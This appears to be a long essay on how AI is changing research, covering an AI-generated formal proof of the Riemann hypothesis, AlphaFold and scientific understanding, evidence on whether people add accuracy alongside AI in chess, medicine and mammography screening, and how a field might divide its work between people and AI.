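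Tao extends this into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks in its best form. He considers the last stage the most valuable. AI has greatly sped up the first two, so verified proofs may pile up faster than people can absorb them. He also warns that AI could make explanations too smooth. When a human author struggles with a step, the writing usually shows it, and readers learn where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers.

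The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a related point in 1999 with an imaginary machine, which Enayat describes. Anyone can type in a mathematical statement, and the machine replies "true" or "false". If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could stop writing them. But Rav thought they would lose most of mathematics if they did, because proofs also contain the methods and connections that people use on the next problem. For example, computers had already confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for the first 12 trillion relevant cases, and Pagel notes that almost nobody thought it was false, so a bare "true" would have surprised few people. She expects the more valuable discoveries to be new links between parts of mathematics, hidden somewhere in the millions of lines.

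In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tao by making understanding part of the definition of a proof. They argue that proofs have a special place in mathematics because a reader can in principle check one for herself instead of trusting someone else. With 17 million lines of code, she does have to trust a checker, but she can choose among several, run them herself and read their source code, so she depends on others much less than the Martians depended on Simon. Whether to call what Alpöge released a "proof" is mostly a question of wording, but calling it one is less likely to mislead, since people who hear that there is no proof will think the theorem is still in doubt.

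One objection to Tao's rule is that not all mathematicians share the values behind it. Hales writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. By that standard, a verified proof provides the main benefit even if nobody can explain it.

Such a proof can also be useful immediately. Mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then", and Maier estimates that thousands of published results assume it. All of those that assume only what Alpöge proved now hold unconditionally. Within two days, volunteers had formally derived one of them, a classical inequality about the sums of divisors of whole numbers, by combining the archive with earlier Lean code.

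Once people have chosen a good question and worked out what would follow from the answer, they can use the answer without knowing why it is true. Cohn (2026), *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues instead that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Cohn is right about choosing questions, but the argument does not cover answers whose consequences are already known. Number theorists had worked out what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had a proof. Hardly anyone had done this for most of the problems in OpenAI's October release, so unexplained answers to them are worth much less.

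The rule could also delay the understanding it is meant to protect. Alpöge could not have given an expert-level talk on the whole argument in November. If he had waited until he could, Rubinstein and Holtz would have had nothing to explain, and hundreds of mathematicians would not have crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, a talk that Plus Maths describes in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Tao could answer that posting files for others to study is different from publishing a finished paper. That would preserve the rule, but only for journals, where it makes most sense. An unexplained proof is still a complete reason to believe the theorem, though journals may reasonably ask for more because it is an incomplete contribution to mathematics.

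### AlphaFold and scientific understanding

No kernel can certify a claim about nature, so scientists have to establish its truth by experiment. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape and gives a confidence score for each part of its chain of amino acids. In the blind test that it won in 2020, organisers compared predictions with structures that laboratories had worked out but not released. AlphaFold's median accuracy score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Durán and Formanek had this kind of record in mind, and biologists are justified in relying on a high-confidence prediction for a protein of a familiar type.

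Biologists can easily misread an AlphaFold prediction, even when the predicted shape is accurate. AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had measured, often in crystals, and it usually returns one fixed shape. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and some have stretches with no settled shape, so it is a mistake to assume that the prediction shows everything a protein does in a living cell.

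AlphaFold also does not explain how a protein folds, which matters partly because misfolded proteins play a part in diseases such as Alzheimer's. Physical forces fold the chain into its shape, often in less than a second. AlphaFold does not reproduce this process and relies heavily on related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain have tended to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. Those related proteins play no part in the physical folding, so the evidence behind the prediction is different from the cause of the shape. Someone who could follow every calculation inside AlphaFold might therefore still not know why the protein folds as it does.

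Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill (2025) tested how much physics such programs have learned, in *Investigating Whether Deep Learning Models for Co-folding Learn the Physics of Protein–Ligand Interactions*. They took proteins that hold a small molecule in a pocket and changed the amino acids lining the pocket so that the molecule should no longer bind there. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often put it in the pocket anyway. The programs seem to have relied partly on examples in their training data of the molecule in that pocket. This matters for reliability too, because drug designers often need predictions about changes not found in nature.

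Philosophers disagree about whether a model like AlphaFold gives scientists understanding. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose consequences they can foresee in outline without calculating. For example, people who understand gases can tell you that a sealed can will burst if you heat it enough. Nobody can look at AlphaFold's internal numbers and foresee what a mutation will do, so by this test it predicts without providing understanding. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that understanding is limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than by the model's opacity. In her view, scientists can gather that evidence without examining the model's internal workings.

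Some of this disagreement disappears once we ask what the scientists are trying to understand. Victoria Deneke and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how sperm attach to eggs. AlphaFold predicted that a little-studied protein called Tmem81 joins two others on the surface of the sperm, and that the three together bind to a protein on the egg. The researchers then removed the gene for Tmem81 from male zebrafish, which became infertile. They now understand fertilisation better, but they learned nothing about why Tmem81 folds as it does. Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that opacity does little harm when scientists use a model to find an idea that they then test by other means. His later criticism of the Riemann proof is consistent with this, because there the machine supplied the justification as well as the idea.

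The psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri are more worried about what scientists believe they understand. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024) describes three illusions. Scientists may think that they can explain something because they have a tool that predicts it. A biologist who can look up any protein's shape in seconds, for example, might well feel that she knows how proteins fold until she has to explain it. Scientists may also think that they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. And they may think that AI has no point of view, when it reflects its makers' choices and the data they used.

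When Messeri and Crockett wrote, their evidence came mostly from research on how people overestimate their own knowledge, not from studies of scientists who use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues (2026), has since provided some evidence about the second illusion, drawn from about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI research covered a range of topics nearly 5% narrower. The larger output may partly reflect which scientists use AI, since ambitious researchers in well-funded fields probably adopt it first. The narrowing is small and concerns what scientists study, so it doesn't show that they understand their subjects less well or overestimate how well they understand them. To test that, researchers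 could ask biologists who use AlphaFold to rate how well they understand folding, have them explain it step by step, and then see how far their ratings drop.

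## How to tell whether a person still adds accuracy

People who cannot follow how a system reaches its answers can still measure whether the answers improve when a person works with it. Complementarity means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives a common formal version, in which the team's loss, a measure of its errors, must be smaller than the loss of either member working alone.

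A person adds accuracy if the person and the model together do better than the model alone. It is easy to compare the pair with the person alone instead, which only shows whether the model helps. In one trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed patients from written cases. Students with a language model named the right disease 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The model clearly helped the students, but they added accuracy only if the model would have scored below 77.5% alone, and they reduced it if the model would have scored higher.

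### When overruling the AI pays

Suppose an AI system answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Each question then falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the AI is right, only the person is right, or both are wrong.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63% | 27% |
| AI wrong | 7% | 3% |

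When the two agree, the pair gives the answer they share, so a gain or loss can come only from the disagreements. Suppose the person has the last word. Let r be the share of the 7% in which she overrules the AI, and w the share of the 27% in which she does. The pair's accuracy in per cent is

63 + 7r + 27(1 − w) = 90 + 7r − 27w.

This exceeds 90 only if 7r is greater than 27w, so she has to overrule the AI more than 27 ÷ 7, or about 3.9, times as often when she is right as when she is wrong. Suppose she overrules it in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. She has some ability to tell when the AI is mistaken, since she is three times as likely to overrule it then, but the pair scores 88.8%, which is less than the 90% the AI scores alone. If she overruled it in only 10% of the second group, the pair would score 91.5%. If she always knew which of them was right, it would score 97%.

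Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the pair keeps every answer on which both agree, the pair is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. Their proof doesn't require independent errors. I assumed independence only to calculate the 7 and the 27.

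The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves. Against an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same person would have to overrule it more than 42 times as often when she is right as when she is wrong, and even perfect judgment would add only 0.7 percentage points. If the two are equally accurate, the ratio is 1, so any ability to tell which of them is right improves accuracy.

The calculation works better for a yes-or-no question than for a diagnosis chosen from a long list. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that with more than two possible answers, a pair can settle on one that neither member first proposed.

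### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, so results from different tasks can be compared. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | Experiments | Effect |
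|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | +0.64 |
| Better of the two alone | All | −0.23 |
| Better of the two alone | Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Better of the two alone | Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Better of the two alone | AI more accurate than person | −0.54 |
| Better of the two alone | Person more accurate than AI | +0.46 |

The first two rows show why enthusiasts and sceptics can cite the same experiments. People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 of the 370 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although results were significantly better on creative tasks than on decisions.

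The last two rows fit the calculation. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. If errors on the hotel reviews were independent, people needed to overrule the AI more than 2.2 times as often when they were right as when they were wrong to improve on the AI, and evidently they didn't. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews probably have little idea which of their own judgments to trust.

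Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the results provide little evidence about arrangements in which the person and the AI do separate parts of the task.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cautions that the experiments mostly tested classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and predate the strongest language models. Better models make it harder for a person to add accuracy, but they can also take in what the person knows and respond to it.

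At least one newer experiment found that adding a person helped. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard formula recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, a person with the formula and the model with the formula. This shows that people can still improve on a language model at such work, but the experiment covered only three patterns of demand, so it doesn't show how often they do.

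### Teams of people and chess engines

Chess has the longest record of teams that pair a person with a computer. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov wanted people and machines to play as partners, as he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each consulting a computer, and tied 3–3. No engine played alone, so the match couldn't show whether a person with an engine was stronger than an engine alone.

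The case for teams of people and computers rests mainly on the "freestyle" chess tournaments that began in 2005, in which players could use any help. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first of the major series as "ZackS", according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They had ordinary club ratings of 1685 and 1398, and used three computers and four engines. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his strong partner, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. The supercomputer Hydra entered twice, once with human intervention and once without, and missed the quarter-finals both times, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*.

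Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Writers on AI have repeated the remark ever since, and the web page *ai chess* quotes it. One four-game final is weak evidence for it. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes the qualifying round of the sixth Freestyle tournament, held in June 2007. An engine playing by itself on 32 processors came first of 112 entries, and an entry named ZackS finished 54th. About half the entrants let their engines play unaided, and so did five of the ten listed qualifiers, as one would expect if the human contribution made no difference.

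Other evidence from those years favours the teams. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams consistently took first place overall in the eight tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used a 2013 engine to grade moves from the same period. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's first choice, 85 came from freestyle events. But the freestyle players' average error was slightly larger than that of engines alone.

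By 2014, teams of people and chess engines had a small advantage over engines playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 rounds the teams had won 24 games against unaided engines, lost 13 and drawn 59. If the two sides had been equally strong, a split at least this uneven in the 37 decisive games would occur by chance about one time in ten. Teams could also use several computers at once, so some of their advantage may have come from extra hardware. One private engine on powerful machines scored exactly even against the teams. In 2017 an engine won another freestyle tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best team came third.

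Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines, shows how little people can still add. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error, as he explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and all of those were draws, according to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The draws show that one player's contribution is hardly ever enough to beat another player, but they don't prove that people contribute nothing, because these players compete with each other and not with unaided engines.

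Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations suggest why the contribution shrank. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with versions of the engine Leela, and had a third program choose between their moves when they disagreed. When the two were similar in strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a fixed opponent and Leela alone scored 0.35, with a draw counted as half a win. Together they scored about 0.50 when a strong engine chose between their moves, and 0.54 with a program trained to recognise which partner did better in which positions. With versions of Leela increasingly stronger than Maia, the gains shrank and then disappeared.

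The weaker partner still had some better moves to offer. An "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue found substantial gains even in very unequal teams, but it used the opponent's future replies, which no real player can know. The few positions where the weaker partner's move was better were hard to recognise. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) describes the same problem for people, who have fewer chances to improve on an engine's choices as engines get better, but just as many chances to make them worse.

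Choosing between engines was once an important part of the person's job, but a program can now do this too, as Tyler Cowen observes in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). He cites a DeepMind system that combined up to ten differently trained players and beat the company's chess program AlphaZero, which played alone. A combination of different players may still be better at chess than a single one, but it doesn't have to include a person.

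### Doctors with AI

In a 2024 randomised trial, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors gained almost nothing from access to the model, presumably because they didn't adopt enough of its answers or didn't ask it the right questions. However, the cases were already written up, so the trial didn't test how well doctors gather the relevant information, which is much of their skill.

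To examine when doctors change their minds, Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns show the number of times doctors kept their first answer when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Rightly overruled AI | Wrongly overruled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
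| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Doctors and AI together outperformed either alone in the three studies where doctors were more accurate than the AI, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern.

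In all four failures, people made far more errors by keeping their own wrong answers than by accepting wrong answers from the AI. On the knee scans, doctors who were wrong at first and saw a right answer from the AI kept their own in 238 of 284 cases (84%). Doctors who were right at first and saw a wrong answer kept theirs in 202 of 223 cases (91%). These counts point to a different explanation from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues propose, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

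Five of the seven studies, including all four failures, used simulated AI. The two that used a real system, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, both found gains. The X-ray study used only 12 images, so its nine-point gain may not hold up elsewhere.

Another way to combine doctors' and AI models' answers is to pool them rather than give one doctor the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. Pooling can make use of those differences without relying on any one doctor to notice when the AI is wrong, but it requires several opinions on each patient.

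### The Swedish mammography trial

Most of these studies used recorded or written cases. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested AI in actual breast cancer screening, and Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In both groups, radiologists decided whom to call back.

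Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, it also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This is strong evidence that a hospital can replace standard double reading with AI-supported reading and find more cancers with less work.

The two percentages count a cancer as missed if it was found between screenings. Such cancers were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. These figures imply that for every 100 cancers that standard reading missed, it found about 282, while screening with AI missed 88 and found about 363. So screening with AI found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer were found between screenings. Many of the other 69 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, but some might never have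 caused any harm.

The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it shows that AI helped the radiologists. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's accuracy, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. They may have dismissed hundreds of false alarms or rejected tumours that the AI had marked.

Researchers could try to estimate the software's accuracy on its own from the stored risk scores, by checking which women it would have called back at a given cut-off. But women whom only the software suspected usually had no biopsy, so the estimate would miss some of the software's correct calls and tend to understate its accuracy. A fair test would need a third group in which the software alone decided which women to send home. Few ethics committees would have allowed such a group when the trial began, but the trial's results make it easier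 to defend.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Some errors are much worse than others, so a score that counts them all equally can understate a person's value. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples. Suppose a doctor who reviews a program's answers prevents five missed cancers in every 10,000 patients but causes 100 unnecessary follow-up scans. Together they are less accurate than the program alone, but her review is worth having if a missed cancer is more than 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, leaving aside the cost of her time. The hospital would have to check that she catches the serious errors, because people may assume that she does.

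Accountability is a more common reason. Patients want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, and the law may require a doctor to make it. If the doctor makes the final decision and overrules the program as the person in the first example did, accuracy falls from 90% to 88.8%, or 12 more wrong answers per 1,000 patients. At five minutes a case, she also spends 83 hours reviewing those 1,000 cases. Giving her less time saves money, but she then takes the blame for errors she had too little time to catch.

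People can have some of what they want from accountability without letting a doctor overrule the program. She can still explain a result to a patient, investigate a complaint and order a further test, and the hospital can take legal responsibility for the program as it does for its other equipment. This will not satisfy patients who want a person to make the decision. They may reasonably accept a few more errors in return for that, provided someone tells them about the errors.

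A hospital that already checks the program against patients' later diagnoses could also have doctors read one scan in twenty before seeing the program's answer. This would take 5% of the time needed to read every scan, and it would help the doctors stay in practice. It would also show how often the doctors are right when the program is wrong, and how often the program is right when they are wrong. The hospital needs to know this before letting either overrule the other.

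## How to divide a field's work between people and AI

A hospital can measure the errors that its doctors and its AI make, and then decide who reads which scans. A research field is harder to organise, because nobody assigns researchers to problems and the value of one person's work depends on what everyone else is doing. If a hundred mathematicians are already trying one approach, one more mathematician adds little, however good she is.

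In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. Suppose there are ten chemists. Once five people are working on a method, extra people don't improve its chance of success, which is 50% for method A and 30% for method B. If all ten choose A, the community has a 50% chance of finding the structure. If five choose each, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. But if each chemist simply chooses the method more likely to work, all ten will choose A.

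Kitcher answered that ambition can spread researchers across different methods. If all ten chemists work on method A, each has about a 5% chance of winning the credit. A chemist who thinks she has a 10% chance of making method B work on her own improves her chance of credit by switching, even though she agrees that A is the better method.

### Many copies of one researcher

Kitcher's problem seems to go away if an AI system is as good as these chemists, much faster and easy to copy. The copies don't compete for credit, so whoever runs them can assign half to each method, or run as many as each method needs.

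But somebody has to think of method B. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so without other instructions they will tend to favor the same method, and a thousand copies trying method A still have a 50% chance of success. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt raises this worry in Epoch AI's interview *Daniel Litt*. He says that only three or four models can solve mathematical problems reasonably well, and that they differ much less than people do. The models tend to solve the same benchmark problems, whereas each problem in the benchmarks has been solved by at least one person. The comparison is a little unfair, since people usually put a problem in a benchmark because somebody knows the answer, but the overlap between models is still a reason for concern.

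Telling copies of a model to try different approaches helps, but only with approaches the model can generate. Using several models helps more if their makers trained them differently. People add further variety, as long as they don't all start by asking the same model which approach to take.

### Five stages and a bottleneck

Finding a proof is only the first of Tao's five stages. Suppose it takes 40% of the work, while verifying the proof takes 15%, explaining it 20%, getting other mathematicians to accept it 15%, and absorbing it into the standard theory 10%. If AI does the first stage instantly, 60% of the work remains, so the whole process can go at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. The next table extends the calculation.

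| Stages that become free | Work left | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 60% | 1.67 times |
| Finding and verifying | 45% | 2.2 times |
| Finding, verifying and explaining | 25% | 4 times |
| All but absorption | 10% | 10 times |

Further gains in how fast AI finds proofs soon add little to the overall speed of the work. If AI makes that stage ten times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.56 times as fast. Even if finding proofs took no time at all, the process would be only 1.67 times as fast.

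In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports that AI can now often do in minutes what used to take him hours. Yet he estimates that it makes him only about 50% more productive, because he also has to think of theorems, write them up and reorganise the result. A 50% gain is what one would expect if a third of his work now took no time. The estimate is one person's guess, and he suspects that the gain is small partly because he still follows his old routine.

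The calculation assumes that every result goes through all five stages, but Tao expects many to pile up partway through. He calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and warns that journals, prizes and hiring rules are all based on proofs being scarce. By August, the online database of Erdős problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to check.

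Suppose a field used to find 100 proofs a year and could absorb 120. If AI raises the number found to 1,000, the backlog grows by 880 a year. One benefit is that mathematicians can choose the best 120, whereas before they had no surplus to choose from. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, has suggested that mathematics might come to resemble museum curation, with people picking from AI's discoveries. But a curator would have to look at all 1,000 results, at least briefly, to find the best 120, which also takes time.

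### Do the later stages resist automation?

Tao believes that absorption into the standard theory is the stage AI can do least to speed up. Someone has to restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one and connect it to related results. A good test came early in 2026, when the company Math Inc used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The resulting 200,000 lines of Lean code were correct, but the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's shared library, could not simply add them, because the code had no general definitions or lemmas that other people could build on. In April, Bessis (2026) judged in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the best models had almost no ability to turn such code into library mathematics.

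In August, an OpenAI model constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite ones cannot approximate. It did this by bridging a gap between papers from 2016 and 2019 by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. Kun and Thom quickly simplified the argument and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts emerged when people engaged with the proof, and that AI was not yet producing them.

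AI's current limits in mathematics may be temporary. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, recalls earlier predictions about what AI would never do. People first said that a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that one that could win contests would never do research. The computer scientist Boaz Barak warns in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) that anyone who hopes AI is inherently unable to pose problems, explain proofs or build theories will be disappointed. Claude's help in rapidly shortening the Riemann proof partly supports their view. A shorter proof is not yet a theory, but finding one is part of the work that Tao describes.

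Acceptance is hard to automate for a different reason. A machine might one day write better textbooks than any person, but that would only help mathematicians understand results faster, and they would still have to do the understanding themselves. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, told Understanding AI that he once had to read through a 500-page textbook to learn whether its methods applied to his problem, whereas AI now points him to the results he needs. Better models could ease this bottleneck a good deal, but they could remove it only if mathematicians stopped caring whether people understand the results, which would change the aim of the field.

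### Proposals from mathematicians

Sixteen mathematicians, philosophers and other scholars wrote the best-known set of rules, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it in June, and more than 3,000 people had signed it by August. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to search actively for earlier work that a model may have drawn on without citing, and to take sole responsibility for the correctness of what they publish. It asks professional organisations to consider requiring a human description of the central arguments in any automated proof, and to support public laboratories that don't depend on AI companies. It warns that researchers may otherwise choose questions because machines can answer them rather than because they are important.

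The rule on responsibility is sensible, and people can follow it even when AI has done most of the work, since an author can answer for a proof that Lean has checked. The declaration also holds that credit should go only to people, which is harder to defend. Levent Alpöge credited the decisive idea in the Riemann proof to Claude. If he had taken the credit, readers would have learned less about what AI can do. A defender of the declaration could reply that he should mention Claude's part under the tools he used, but then the disagreement is mostly over where in the paper to put the same information.

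Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks the problem is what the profession rewards. In what he calls the theorem economy, mathematicians create much of their value by inventing concepts but earn their jobs by proving theorems. He made his reputation by solving a classical conjecture, using a definition from an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He considers the definition the better work. The system worked because people could seldom prove a hard conjecture without a new idea, so a proof was good evidence of one. AI makes that evidence weaker, partly because it can search the whole literature for results that nobody has yet combined. Bessis calls this store of unclaimed results the Overhang and expects it to be enormous.

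Credit for being first can also discourage people from doing the rest of the work. Bessis once announced a theorem on his last slide at a conference, hoping somebody would write it up. Nobody did, and he thinks this was because his announcement had removed the reward. The Mathlib volunteers had spent years working towards a formal version of Viazovska's proof when Math Inc announced its own, and Bessis says nobody will now get credit for cleaning it up. In Kitcher's example, chemists took up the neglected method because they wanted credit. If AI gets the credit for proofs and people get none for explaining them, the same motive will lead people away from the stages where the field needs them most.

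Bessis wants mathematicians to say openly that their product is understanding, and to judge one another accordingly. He also proposes a scale of mathematical automation, like the levels used for self-driving cars, on which a perfect score on First Proof might count as level 3 out of 10. Tao wants less prestige for being the first to solve a problem and more for exposition, refereeing and the slow work of building the standard theory. But a committee can check whether someone proved a theorem much more easily than whether she clarified a subject. Bessis concedes that the old system protected mathematics against nepotism for this reason. Any replacement will rely more on opinion, which may hurt young mathematicians without powerful friends.

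In April, Bessis described a nightmare in which an AI company would spend a few billion dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and, within a year, produce a two-million-line Lean proof that nobody could read. He didn't expect exactly this to happen, but such a proof arrived seven months later and was more than eight times as long.

Litt thinks the core problem is institutional. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagined a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. In the worst case, he told The Washington Post, AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to keep human experts, and their expertise dies out. He thinks mathematicians will avoid this, but that it may well happen if universities change nothing. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) claims that people can come to understand mathematics more deeply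 even as new results depend on them less.

A good thought experiment supports his view. Suppose a library held a proof of every theorem, with guides who could find and explain any of them. Mathematicians would rush in to ask about the problems they care about. This shows that curiosity would survive, but not that anyone would pay for it. Collas (2026) argues that universities have never known how to pay for the process by which people reach a shared understanding.

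Klowden and Tao consider AI fairly safe for checking what people have made, but they would let it create only what people or other tools can verify. This rule applies outside mathematics too. They call creating new content "blue-team" work and checking it "red-team" work, terms borrowed from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team looks for weaknesses in it.

This rule now permits a great deal in mathematics, because Lean can verify proofs of any length, but it permits less in other fields. Suppose a historian asks a model to summarise 400 letters in an archive. She can look up each letter the summary quotes, but to find out whether it omits an important one she has to read all 400, which is the work she wanted to avoid. She could read 40 at random and see whether the summary misses anything important in them. If it does, she shouldn't rely on it. If it doesn't,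 it may still have missed a single letter that changes the story, so she might use the summary to decide what to read first, but not to claim that the archive contains nothing on a subject.

The rule also covers only correctness. A company could follow it perfectly and publish 10,000 verified theorems that nobody wants.

### Is the human role in research ending?

Tsimerman expects AI to become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do" very soon. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, disagrees about the consequences. He expects people to supply theories and frameworks while AI handles the technical details, and mathematicians to keep redefining what counts as a technical detail as the machines improve. They have already done this with calculations that once counted as research. But this strategy works only while people still do some of the work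 better than AI, or still want people to do it.

In February the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described an extreme possibility on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026). AI could become so good at proving theorems that if it fails to settle a conjecture, people might as well not try. Whether they would be right not to try depends on how much the abilities of people and AI overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 open conjectures, of which people could settle 100 with enough work, and AI settles 395. If those 395 include 95 of the 100, people can settle only 5 of the remaining 605, or less than 1%. If AI's successes are instead unrelated to which conjectures people could settle, people can still settle about 60 of the 605, or 10%, the same share as in the original 1,000. Litt's observation that models resemble one another more than people do gives some hope of the second case, but it is little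 evidence of how people differ from models.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* argued in August that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. After the Riemann proof in November, anyone defending that view has to base it on theory building and choosing questions rather than solving hard problems.

Others doubt that people would carry on even if they could. Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, argues that very few people can keep up an activity out of love alone, because they also want to be useful and to have status. Tsimerman admits he does mathematics largely because he enjoys solving problems and is good at it, and he thinks many people like him might stop if AI solved all the problems. These doubts are a serious objection to Litt's library, where the mathematicians ask questions but never answer any.

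The economics writer Noah Smith thinks mathematicians will still keep their jobs, because they are cheap. In Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, he estimates that all academic mathematicians in the United States together earn at most $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about what Americans spend on Halloween candy. Most are paid mainly to teach, and much of their research has no commercial use, so he concludes that society already pays for human understanding and will continue to.

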